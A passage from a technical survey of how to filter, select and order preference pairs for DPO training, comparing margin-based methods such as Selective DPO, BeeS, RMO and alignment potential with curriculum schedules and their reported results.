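On UltraFeedback, models trained on near-zero-margin pairs scored 6 to 10 points lower than models trained on random pairs, while those trained on the most negative pairs scored 46 to 57 points lower. Training only on negative-margin pairs teaches the model the reverse of what GPT-4 prefers. In the full dataset, other pairs outweigh them, so they do less harm there than in this experiment. Even so, the results suggest that much of the benefit of filtering could come from removing negative-margin pairs rather than near-ties.

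Selective DPO discards both negative-margin and near-zero-margin pairs. Models readily learn negative-margin pairs in isolation, so these pairs are not beyond their capacity in any simple sense. The capacity explanation fits near-zero pairs better, although random labels could also explain why models learn them slowly.

The TL;DR results don't fit this pattern. Training on pairs with near-zero implicit margins gave a win rate 12 points higher than training on those with the most positive margins, and training on random pairs did better than either. Each win rate comes from 400 test prompts and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap. Perhaps the small scoring model had learned some tendency from its 2,000 training pairs that GPT-4 rated poorly in summaries, and the pairs with the largest implicit margins reinforced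 it. On HH, even the pairs with the most positive explicit margins did slightly worse than random ones. BeeS was at or near the top on all three datasets, which is the best argument for combining the sources.

### Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback

For their main test, Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. They used the original UltraFeedback and a version in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

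| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base model (%) | UltraFeedback, instruct model (%) | Llama responses, base model (%) | Llama responses, instruct model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Full dataset | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

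BeeS beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and by 3.6 to 4.0 points in raw win rate. Random subsets did worse than the full dataset every time, so the gain does not come from shorter training. A single margin was enough to get most of the gain. On UltraFeedback, the implicit margin alone came within 0.3 points of BeeS, and on the Llama responses the explicit margin came within 1.3. The team ran each experiment only once, so differences this small could easily be noise. Combining the margins mainly saves the developer from guessing which one suits the dataset.

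Results for other models offer some independent support for the capacity claim. If larger models can use more of the data, they should gain less from filtering. Filtering with BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 39.7% on the full dataset to 46.2%. The 14B version's rate rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%, although its raw win rate rose by 2.9 points.

Training only on large-margin pairs does not by itself prevent likelihood displacement. When the team lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and trained two instruction-tuned models for two epochs on the 6,000 pairs with the largest margins, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In Mistral-7B, the log-probability of chosen responses dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. A lower learning rate or stopping after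 one epoch prevented the collapse.

### Removing only a few pairs

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) filter much more lightly in *RMO*. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, combines a filter with two changes to training. The filter compares the model before DPO with a proxy model trained on the whole dataset. It removes pairs whose margin started negative and fell further during training, then discards most of the remaining pairs whose margin under the proxy is close to zero.

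The margin appears to be the difference in log-probability between the two responses, without a reference model. It therefore tends to be negative when the chosen response is much longer, whatever its quality. The printed formula for the second step would keep the pairs with the smallest margins and drop those with the largest, which is the opposite of what the paper describes, so it probably contains a sign error. With the sign corrected, the rule is close to a hard cut-off. At the paper's threshold of 14, a pair with a margin of 12 has a 2% chance of being kept, and a pair with a margin of 16 has a 98% chance.

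The method changes training in two ways. It mixes pairs with large and small margins in each batch, and it adds a loss term that pushes margins wider. Ru and colleagues tested it on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with about 8,000 pairs from HH. GPT-4o compared each trained model with the original, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Model | DPO (%) | DPO with filter (%) | DPO with mixed batches (%) | Mixed batches and filter (%) | Full method (%) |
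|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 61.3 |

The filter, which removed 6% of the pairs, raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 to 3.7 points. When batches were already mixed, it added at most 1.6 points. Spreading the low-margin pairs evenly across batches thus achieved about as much as removing some of them, without losing any data. For Llama-3.2-1B, the win rate peaked when about 10% of the pairs were removed and declined as more were removed.

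The best share to remove therefore seems to vary widely, from a tenth here to half or more on UltraFeedback. Dataset size may partly explain this, since a strict filter soon leaves too little data when the dataset is small. Removing 10% of 8,000 pairs leaves 7,200, while BeeS kept 6,000 pairs from a dataset more than seven times as large.

### How wide a gap to build

Developers who generate new responses can choose the margin instead of filtering for it. They usually sample several responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether the widest gap works best. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt they selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean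 reward $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $s$ above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each.

The table gives length-controlled win rates when the chosen response is always the best of the 200.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base (%) | Llama-3-8B, instruct (%) | Mistral-7B, base (%) | Mistral-7B, instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
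| Worst | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2s$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - s$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + s$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu + 2s$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Pairs with the narrowest gap gave the worst results for every model, which is consistent with the argument against near-ties. For three of the four models, the win rate changed little over a broad middle range. The widest gap was never the best. Xiao and colleagues suspect that it leads to overfitting, because training loss was lowest on the pairs of best and worst responses. The worst of 200 samples may also be bad in some obvious way that teaches the model little about ordinary mistakes.

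The chosen response's score matters as well as the margin. Three of the datasets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct have the same gap of two standard deviations between the chosen and rejected responses. The win rate was 47.8% when the chosen response was at $\mu + 2s$, 43.7% when it was at $\mu + s$, and 38.8% when it was at $\mu$. A filter based only on the difference in scores would rank these pairs equally.

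Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for $\mu - 2s$, though for normally distributed rewards the worst of five lies on average at about $\mu - 1.2s$. The difference hardly matters, because results vary little across the middle range. With 400 samples per prompt, this method raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best sample with the worst.

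Several recent training recipes set a minimum score gap between the two responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open model, describes pairing the responses that an LLM judge scored highest and lowest. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the best score was above 6. For safety pairs, they required a gap of only 1 and a best score above 3. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum safety gap and an acceptably safe chosen response. Such conditions on the chosen response fit the finding that its absolute quality matters. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) removes only exact ties and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words.

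Papers agree less about whether to remove pairs with very large margins. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from documents, applies the principle of Selective DPO and a minimum score gap but sets no maximum. It deliberately keeps degenerate text among the rejected responses so that the model learns to avoid it. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) keeps only the central 95% of pairs, ranked by the reference model's log-probability margin. Filtering by implicit margin has also become a baseline for newer methods. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares its own method with removing the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins.

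### What filtering loses

The main objection to filtering is that difficult pairs contain useful information. Pang and colleagues support this objection by citing a result from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Xu's team removed pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe. If both responses in a pair were safe, the team marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise, they chose the safer one. They trained Llama-2-7B on three versions of the data.

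| Training data | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |

Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both safety and helpfulness, which supports filtering. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe made the model even safer but much less helpful. Xu and colleagues conclude that discarding too much high-quality data can harm DPO.

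This is weak evidence about low-margin pairs, because the team removed pairs by safety label, not by margin. Two safe responses can differ greatly in helpfulness, and only these pairs had labels recording which response was more helpful. Without them, the model had almost nothing to learn helpfulness from. The result still suggests a risk in filtering by a margin on a single quality, since two responses that nearly tie on safety may differ clearly on another quality.

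The results for Selective DPO itself are better evidence of lost information. Gao and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and all four scored lower than with ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B fell from 30.4% to 14.5% and Llama-3-8B from 54.8% to 48.8%, while Qwen-2.5-7B lost 2.4 points and Gemma-2-9B less than one. The team says Mistral's score fell because many of the discarded pairs involve mathematics and because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic marking did not accept. When they kept the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6%.

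## Selecting pairs the model cannot yet separate

Selective DPO and BeeS discard the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. Qi and colleagues instead advise keeping the lowest 10% and discarding the rest. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that select clear preferences from methods that select pairs on which the model has low confidence. Qi and colleagues' method belongs to the second group, although it measures confidence with a margin.

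### Keeping the lowest tenth

The developer computes every pair's implicit margin using a model already trained with DPO, then trains a different model with standard DPO on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. On the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset, the whole process took Qi and colleagues 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the data.

Their main argument concerns the size of the gradient, which is

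$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\| = \beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})\,\|g_w - g_l\|,$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. If no margin is negative, the pairs closest to zero get the most weight. A further argument comes from information theory. With $p = \sigma(m_{\text{im}})$ as the probability that the chosen response is better, the entropy $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is highest at a margin of zero, so the label on such a pair should be the most informative.

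Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets by training a Llama-3.1-8B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 2.57%.

| Dataset | Lowest 10%, length-controlled (%) | Random 10%, length-controlled (%) | All pairs, length-controlled (%) | Lowest 10%, raw (%) | Random 10%, raw (%) | All pairs, raw (%) |
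|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 | 16.74 | 15.49 | 16.52 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 | 19.38 | 18.57 | 17.54 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 | 19.52 | 17.49 | 16.82 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 | 19.44 | 18.13 | 17.93 |

The lowest 10% beat a random 10% on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points after length control. A difference of that size on one dataset could be noise, but that is less likely when all four differ in the same direction. The method beat the full dataset by 2.4 points on Skywork and 1.1 on RLHFlow, and roughly tied with it on the other two. On Skywork, the random subset also beat the full dataset, so more than half of the gain came from training on fewer pairs.

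Qi and colleagues include a baseline called SDPO, which they credit to Gao and colleagues. It did no better than random selection on any dataset after length control. However, this is little evidence about Selective DPO. Qi and colleagues describe the baseline as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Selective DPO ranks pairs by validation loss and uses no reward model. Qi and colleagues also kept 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback.

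The team also trained reward models on the same selections, starting from Gemma-2-2b-it. Accuracy on RewardBench was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with random subsets, but lower than with the full data on three of the four datasets. Reasoning accuracy fell most. On Skywork, it was 61.4% with the selected pairs, 63.4% with random ones and 83.5% with all of them. Selective DPO, which keeps the easy pairs, also lost accuracy on mathematics, so a narrow selection of either easy or hard pairs may leave out too much reasoning and mathematics.

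### Weaknesses in the gradient argument

The margins come from the scoring model, but the gradient argument is about the model being trained. At the start of DPO, that model has an implicit margin of zero on every pair, so all pairs get the same weight. The ranking can help only if one model's margins predict which pairs will be hard for another to separate. Qi and colleagues believe that they do, and tried three scoring models on Skywork. The resulting reward models reached 75.9% accuracy with Llama-3 scores, 75.0% with Tülu 3 scores and 74.9% with Gemma-2 scores. The reward model was a Gemma-2 model, so the Gemma-2 scores should have had an advantage if the best pairs are those the trained model cannot yet separate, but they did not.

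Gradient size also depends on $\|g_w - g_l\|$, which is small when the two responses affect the parameters in nearly the same way. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0 and a gradient difference of length 2, and another has a margin of 1 and a gradient difference of length 8. Their weights are 0.50 and 0.27, so their gradients have lengths of 1.0 and 2.2, apart from the common factor $\beta$, and the pair with the larger margin produces the larger update.

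A large update is useful only if it moves the model in a good direction. Djuhera and colleagues argue that near-ties produce conflicting gradients. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of a pair's update with an influence function, the inner product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. A positive value means a small training step on the pair should also reduce the validation loss.

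One study scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two small models, split them into thirds by influence, and continued DPO on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed the average test margin below zero. The highest third led to overfitting, while the middle third gave steady improvement. In Llama-3.2-1B, influence and implicit margin correlated at 0.67, so low-margin pairs tended to be among the harmful, low-influence ones.

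Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on pairs from the middle of the ranking. Their method keeps a pair if its implicit margin is middling and so is the difference between its loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the validation pairs. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B beat its SFT starting point 87.1% of the time after training on the kept 64% of pairs, 78.4% after training on all pairs, and 61.2% after training on only the dropped pairs. The dropped pairs come from both ends of the ranking, so this result does not show how much harm the lowest-margin pairs did.

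The most serious gap in Qi and colleagues' argument concerns negative margins. They call these undesirable and derive their result for margins of zero or more. But a footnote confirms that their algorithm ranks pairs by signed value, which puts those with the most negative margins first. The two arguments conflict for these pairs.

| Implicit margin | Gradient weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
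| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The pair at −2 is the best of the three by gradient weight, but no better than the pair at 2 by entropy.

Qi and colleagues do not report how many of their selected pairs have negative margins. If their scoring model contradicted the UltraFeedback labels in 20–30% of pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues' reward model did, every pair in the lowest 10% would have a negative margin. The selected Skywork responses are also longer than average. Chosen responses average 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 overall, and rejected responses average 2,506, compared with 2,337. The implicit margin is a sum over tokens, so long responses can more easily produce extreme margins, and a selection of near-ties would probably contain shorter responses.

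Results for different cut-offs on SHP support the same conclusion. Reward-model accuracy was 62.8% with the 5% of pairs that had the lowest margins, 70.6% with the lowest 10% and 71.1% with the lowest 15%, then stayed close to 70% up to the full dataset. The result at 5% may be poor because the pairs with the very lowest margins include many wrong labels, whose effect fades as the selection grows. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, since 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs and the UltraFeedback selection gave 73.3% with only about 6,100.

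### The alignment potential metric

Huang and colleagues try to combine the advice to choose pairs with large explicit margins and the advice to choose those with small implicit margins, although the two often conflict. One of their examples is a pair of responses to a question about whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. Its explicit margin is 6.9 and its implicit margin is 6.3, so a filter for large explicit margins would keep the pair and a filter for small implicit margins would discard it.

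Their solution follows from the derivation of DPO, in which the best possible model's implicit margin equals the true difference in reward. The distance between the two margins therefore measures how much the current model still has to learn from a pair:

$$M_1 = |m_{\text{ex}} - m_{\text{im}}|.$$

Huang and colleagues make two changes. DPO only pushes margins upwards on a pair with one hard label, so they first drop the absolute value, which gives $M_+ = m_{\text{ex}} - m_{\text{im}}$. To guard against errors by the reward model, they then take the absolute value of each margin separately. The result is the alignment potential metric:

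$$M_{\text{AP}} = |m_{\text{ex}}| - |m_{\text{im}}|.$$

An example shows why they made the second change. The prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and says to reply "No answer" if the passage does not say. The passage does not, but the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2. The language model gave the wrong answer an implicit reward of −8.9 and "No answer" one of −3.4, for a margin of −5.5. Without absolute values, the score is

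$$6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7,$$

nearly seven times the dataset's average for $M_+$, and the mislabelled pair looks extremely valuable. With absolute values, the score is

$$6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7,$$

below the average of about 1.3 for $M_{\text{AP}}$.

The formula also rejects pairs on which the language model is wrong. Suppose a reward model prefers the answer that spiders have eight legs by 6.2, and the language model prefers "six" by 5.5. The score is again 0.7, although the label is correct and the language model has a lot to learn from the pair. Using the metric assumes that when the two models strongly disagree, the label is wrong more often than the language model is. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking the top 10% of pairs under $M_+$ and under $M_{\text{AP}}$ and asking GPT-4 to judge 1,000 from each selection. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for the pairs chosen by $M_{\text{AP}}$,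 which supports the assumption for their data.

Using the metric requires some adjustments. Because the team computes implicit margins with SimPO's reward, the equality between explicit and implicit margins holds only under further assumptions, such as a reference model that gives every response the same probability. To make the two margins comparable, the team also divides each by its standard deviation, $s_{\text{ex}}$ or $s_{\text{im}}$:

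$$M_{\text{AP}} = \frac{|m_{\text{ex}}|}{s_{\text{ex}}} - \alpha\,\frac{|m_{\text{im}}|}{s_{\text{im}}}.$$

The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 5, and most used 1, 2.5 or 5. When $\alpha$ is large, the ranking is almost the same as selecting the pairs with the smallest absolute implicit margins, so the metric doesn't fully determine how much weight each kind of margin should get.

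### Tests of alignment potential

Huang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Each model had its own dataset of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM had scored the responses. The team trained each model with SimPO on 40% of its dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and compared four ways of selecting them: the highest alignment potential, the largest explicit margins, the smallest absolute implicit margins, and random selection.

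Selecting pairs by alignment potential gave the best results for both models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting by either margin alone also beat random selection. The ranking was the same when the team trained Gemma with DPO instead of SimPO, and when another reward model scored Llama's responses.

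In a further test, the models rewrote 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answered the new versions. The team then added 10,000 of the resulting pairs to an initial set of 10,000. For comparison, they added 10,000 unselected pairs from other UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Added pairs | Llama, DPO (%) | Gemma, DPO (%) | Llama, SimPO (%) | Gemma, SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
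| None | 29.8 | 54.0 | 28.5 | 56.9 |
| Unselected UltraFeedback prompts | 42.7 | 62.6 | 35.8 | 66.4 |
| New prompts, largest explicit margins | 40.0 | 63.3 | 41.1 | 66.8 |
| New prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8 | 63.9 | 43.8 | 66.9 |

Alignment potential did better than the explicit margin in every column, though by only 0.1 points for Gemma with SimPO. For Llama with DPO, it did no better than adding more UltraFeedback prompts.

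Zhang and colleagues independently tested alignment potential using DPO on UltraFeedback. They measured each trained model's win rate over its starting point on AlpacaEval. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 80.9% with pairs chosen by alignment potential, 78.4% with all the data and 83.8% with a simpler reward-model filter. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.1%, 63.9% and 69.4%. Alignment potential did better than the full data on both models, but better than the reward-model filter only on Qwen.

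Any method that uses explicit margins also depends on the reward model. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts by how much preferences vary across pairs of their responses. This method worked better than selecting prompts with the largest reward gaps, and its advantage grew when the scores came from a less reliable 1-billion-parameter reward model.

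### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing pairs with the largest gap between the two margins speeds up learning. Consider one prompt with $N$ possible responses. Let $e_i$ be the implicit reward of response $i$ minus its true reward. Only differences between rewards matter, so the model is perfect when all the $e_i$ are equal, and their variance $V$ measures its remaining error. For a pair of responses $i$ and $j$, the metric $M_1$ is $|e_i - e_j|$.

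With the best learning rate, a training step on the pair replaces both errors with their average, which reduces the variance by

$$\frac{(e_i - e_j)^2}{2N}.$$

For a random pair, the expected value of $(e_i - e_j)^2$ is $2V$, so the variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ on average. The pair with the highest $M_1$ has the largest and smallest errors, so their squared difference is at least $4V$ and the factor is at most $1 - 2/N$. With ten responses, reducing the typical error to a tenth of its starting value takes about 44 steps with random pairs and at most 21 with the highest-$M_1$ pairs. In the team's simulations, random selection needed about six times as many steps as selecting the highest-$M_1$ pair.

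The theorem states that selection by $M_1$ needs less than half as many steps as random selection when there are more than two responses. It rests on strong assumptions:

- The model has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, so training on one pair changes no other response except through normalisation.
- The reference model gives all responses the same probability.
- The true rewards are known, and each pair has a soft label equal to its exact Bradley-Terry probability.
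- Every step uses the best learning rate for that pair, and the algorithm selects a new pair after each step.

In the experiments, by contrast, the model shares its parameters across all pairs, training uses hard labels, and the pairs are selected once, before training. The proof also concerns $M_1$ instead of $M_{\text{AP}}$. For the Zulu pair, $M_1$ is 11.7, so the theorem's rule would select a pair that the final metric is meant to reject. The theorem and the metric don't contradict each other, because the theorem assumes correct rewards. When the labels can be trusted, a strong disagreement between model and label means the model has something worth learning from the pair.

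### How both kinds of advice can be right

When one response in a pair is clearly better but the model has not yet learned the difference, the pair has a large explicit margin and a small implicit one. The invented pairs below use the same scale for both margins.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | Rule: large explicit margin | Rule: low implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
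| Clear and already learned | 5 | 4 | 1 | keep | discard |
| Clear but not yet learned | 5 | 0 | 5 | keep | keep |
| Near-tie | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | discard | keep |
| Model contradicts the label | 5 | −4 | 1 | keep | keep |

Both rules keep the clear pair that the model has not learned, which could explain why each beat random selection in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Each rule also keeps pairs of little use, because pairs with large explicit margins include some the model has already learned, and pairs with low implicit margins include near-ties. Alignment potential ranks the clear, unlearned pair far above the others.

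BeeS does not fit this explanation, because it gives higher scores to pairs with large margins of both kinds. With the bounds of −2 and 8 used earlier, the already learned pair scores 0.78 and the unlearned one only 0.37. This may be because the two teams measure the implicit margin at different stages of training. Huang and colleagues use the starting model, before it has trained on any of the pairs, so a large margin suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair. Deng and colleagues use a model that has already trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. A large margin from that model means that the pair's label agrees with a pattern in the other labels, which is some evidence that the label is correct.

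Label reliability also matters. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, notes that the rejected response is sometimes more probable at the start of training and that correcting this requires widening the gap between the two responses. When reward gaps are small but rankings are reliable, the method down-weights more of the pairs the model already separates well. On data with larger gaps, it keeps more of those pairs to compensate for weak or wrongly ordered ones.

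### The conflict over negative margins

Deng and colleagues' results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, and the distinction between quality and learning does not resolve the conflict. Both teams measured implicit margins with a model already trained with DPO. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues got a win rate of 37.0% from training on the pairs with the most negative margins, compared with 82.9% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues selected pairs from the same end of the ranking and did slightly better than random, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

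| | Deng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Llama-3.2-3B after DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset | public Llama-3-8B model after several rounds of DPO |
| Trained model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3 SFT version) |
| Selection from UltraFeedback | 2,000 pairs, about 3% | about 6,100 pairs, 10% |
| Extreme margins | removed before selection | no removal described |
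| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Opponent's answers | Text-Davinci-003 | AlpacaEval 2 reference model |

Neither paper tests which difference is responsible, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The scoring models' margins may conflict with the labels for different reasons. Deng and colleagues' small model learned its preferences from UltraFeedback itself, so its most negative margins mark pairs that contradict the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues' model got its preferences elsewhere, so some of its negative margins may reflect its own biases, and the labels on those pairs could be correct and useful for training another model.

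The size of the selection could also matter. A 10% selection extends closer to a margin of zero than a 3% selection, so it probably contains a smaller share of reversed preferences. The sharp drop at 5% on SHP fits this explanation, although that test used reward models. But Deng and colleagues removed the most extreme margins first, which should have made their selection less harmful.

The two teams may also have used different versions of UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues describe its pairs as the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, whereas Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response at random for their version. Pairs of best and worst responses should have fewer doubtful labels, so a negative margin would more often be the scoring model's mistake. But Qi and colleagues report 61,000 pairs, which matches the size of the randomly paired version, so their description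 may be inaccurate.

Training differences could have changed the size of the effect. Deng and colleagues trained for two epochs, which gives a model more time to learn a reversed preference. The choice of judge and opponent is less likely to explain the conflicting results, since it would have to turn a loss of 46 points into a small gain.

Even if most of Qi and colleagues' pairs had margins close to zero, their results would still partly conflict with Deng and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, where pairs with near-zero implicit margins did about 6 points worse than random pairs. A direct test would be to split Qi and colleagues' selected pairs at a margin of zero, train the same model on equal numbers from each side, and have independent annotators check the labels.

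## Ordering pairs from easy to hard

A curriculum can keep all preference pairs and change only the order in which the model trains on them. The order usually runs from easy to hard, so low-margin pairs come last.

### Building a curriculum

The developer first gives each pair a difficulty score, which can be any of the margins described earlier. Pang and colleagues sort by rating margin, and Gao and colleagues sort by validation loss. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), which concerns image generators, describes using a reward model to rank several images for the same prompt and treating pairs with close ranks as hard.

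The developer can then sort all the pairs by score. A coarser method is to divide them into a few buckets of increasing difficulty and shuffle the pairs within each bucket.

The pace determines how soon harder pairs appear. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, adapt a schedule from machine translation. Each pair has a difficulty rank $d$ from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and at step $t$ of $T$ the model trains only on pairs with $d \le c(t)$, where

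$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

and $c_0$ is the share of the data available at the start. With $c_0 = 0.1$, the model begins with the easiest 10% of pairs. It has access to 51% a quarter of the way through training and 71% at the halfway point.

This schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. Suppose every batch is a random draw from the eligible pairs. A pair of difficulty $d > c_0$ becomes eligible when $c(t) = d$, and after that its chance of selection is proportional to $1/c(t)$. Adding up these chances over the rest of training shows that it appears

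$$\frac{2(1-d)}{1-c_0^2}$$

times as often as under ordinary random sampling. With $c_0 = 0.1$, the easiest pairs appear 1.8 times as often, and the hardest tenth only about 0.1 times as often on average. The schedule therefore acts partly as a filter.

A preference pair can be difficult because its prompt is demanding or because its two responses are close in quality, and a single score doesn't separate the two. The email pair has a simple prompt and two nearly equal responses, while a request for a long proof may come with one correct response and one that is obviously wrong. A developer can score the prompt and the closeness of the responses separately, arrange the pairs in a grid, and choose the order in which to train on them. One order covers all the clear pairs, from simple prompts to demanding ones, before any near-ties. Another covers all the simple prompts first, including those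 with near-ties, which puts many low-margin pairs early in training.

The last decision is whether to update the reference model between stages. If each stage uses the previous stage's final model as its reference, every implicit reward margin returns to zero and every pair starts again with a gradient weight of 0.5. If the reference model stays fixed, pairs that the model ranks against their labels start the new stage with the largest weights, even where the labels are wrong. Updating also lets the model move further from the SFT model, because the loss measures change only from the latest reference. The developer can update at fixed points or whenever the KL divergence from the reference model passes a limit.

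### The last pairs also get the smallest updates

DPO runs usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. When pairs are sorted from easy to hard, the hardest pairs therefore get the smallest updates because they come last. The table shows this effect for one pass through the sorted data without warm-up. The shares are fractions of the summed learning rate, which is a fair guide to total update size with an optimiser such as Adam.

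| Part of the data | Linear decay: average rate (% of peak) | Linear decay: share of total (%) | Cosine decay: average rate (% of peak) | Cosine decay: share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 87.5 | 43.8 | 95.0 | 47.5 |
| Second quarter | 62.5 | 31.3 | 68.6 | 34.3 |
| Third quarter | 37.5 | 18.8 | 31.4 | 15.7 |
| Hardest quarter | 12.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

In random order, each quarter of the pairs would get about 25% of the learning rate summed over training. A sorted run can therefore beat a random one even if order itself has no effect, because the model learns less from the difficult pairs. A constant learning rate would solve this problem, as would a shuffled run that scaled each pair's influence to match the learning rate it had in the sorted run. A reverse-order control would not, because cosine decay would then give the hardest quarter 47.5% of the total.

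Repeated passes over the data weaken the confound between pair difficulty and learning rate. If the learning rate decays linearly over five epochs, each in the same easy-to-hard order, the hardest quarter of the pairs gets about 21% of the learning rate summed over all steps.

### Curri-DPO

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced Curri-DPO (first spelled Curry-DPO), an early DPO curriculum, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. It needs four rated responses per prompt. The best is always the chosen response, and the rejected response is the worst in the first stage, the third-best in the second and the second-best in the last. The model from each stage is the reference model for the next.

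The difficulty ranking applies only within a prompt, so one prompt's "easy" pair can have a smaller rating margin than another prompt's "hard" pair. For example, the "easy" pair has a margin of 1.5 when a prompt's responses are rated 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, while the "hard" pair has a margin of 4 when they are rated 9, 5, 3 and 1.

The team trained a Zephyr-7B SFT model on 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a Mistral-7B model on human-rated conversations from OpenAssistant. GPT-4 scored the results. The win rates below compare each trained model with its SFT starting point, on 1,000 test prompts from UltraFeedback and 242 from OpenAssistant.

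| Training | Zephyr, MT-Bench | Zephyr, win rate (%) | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst pairs only | 7.08 | 82.9 | 5.32 | 67.4 |
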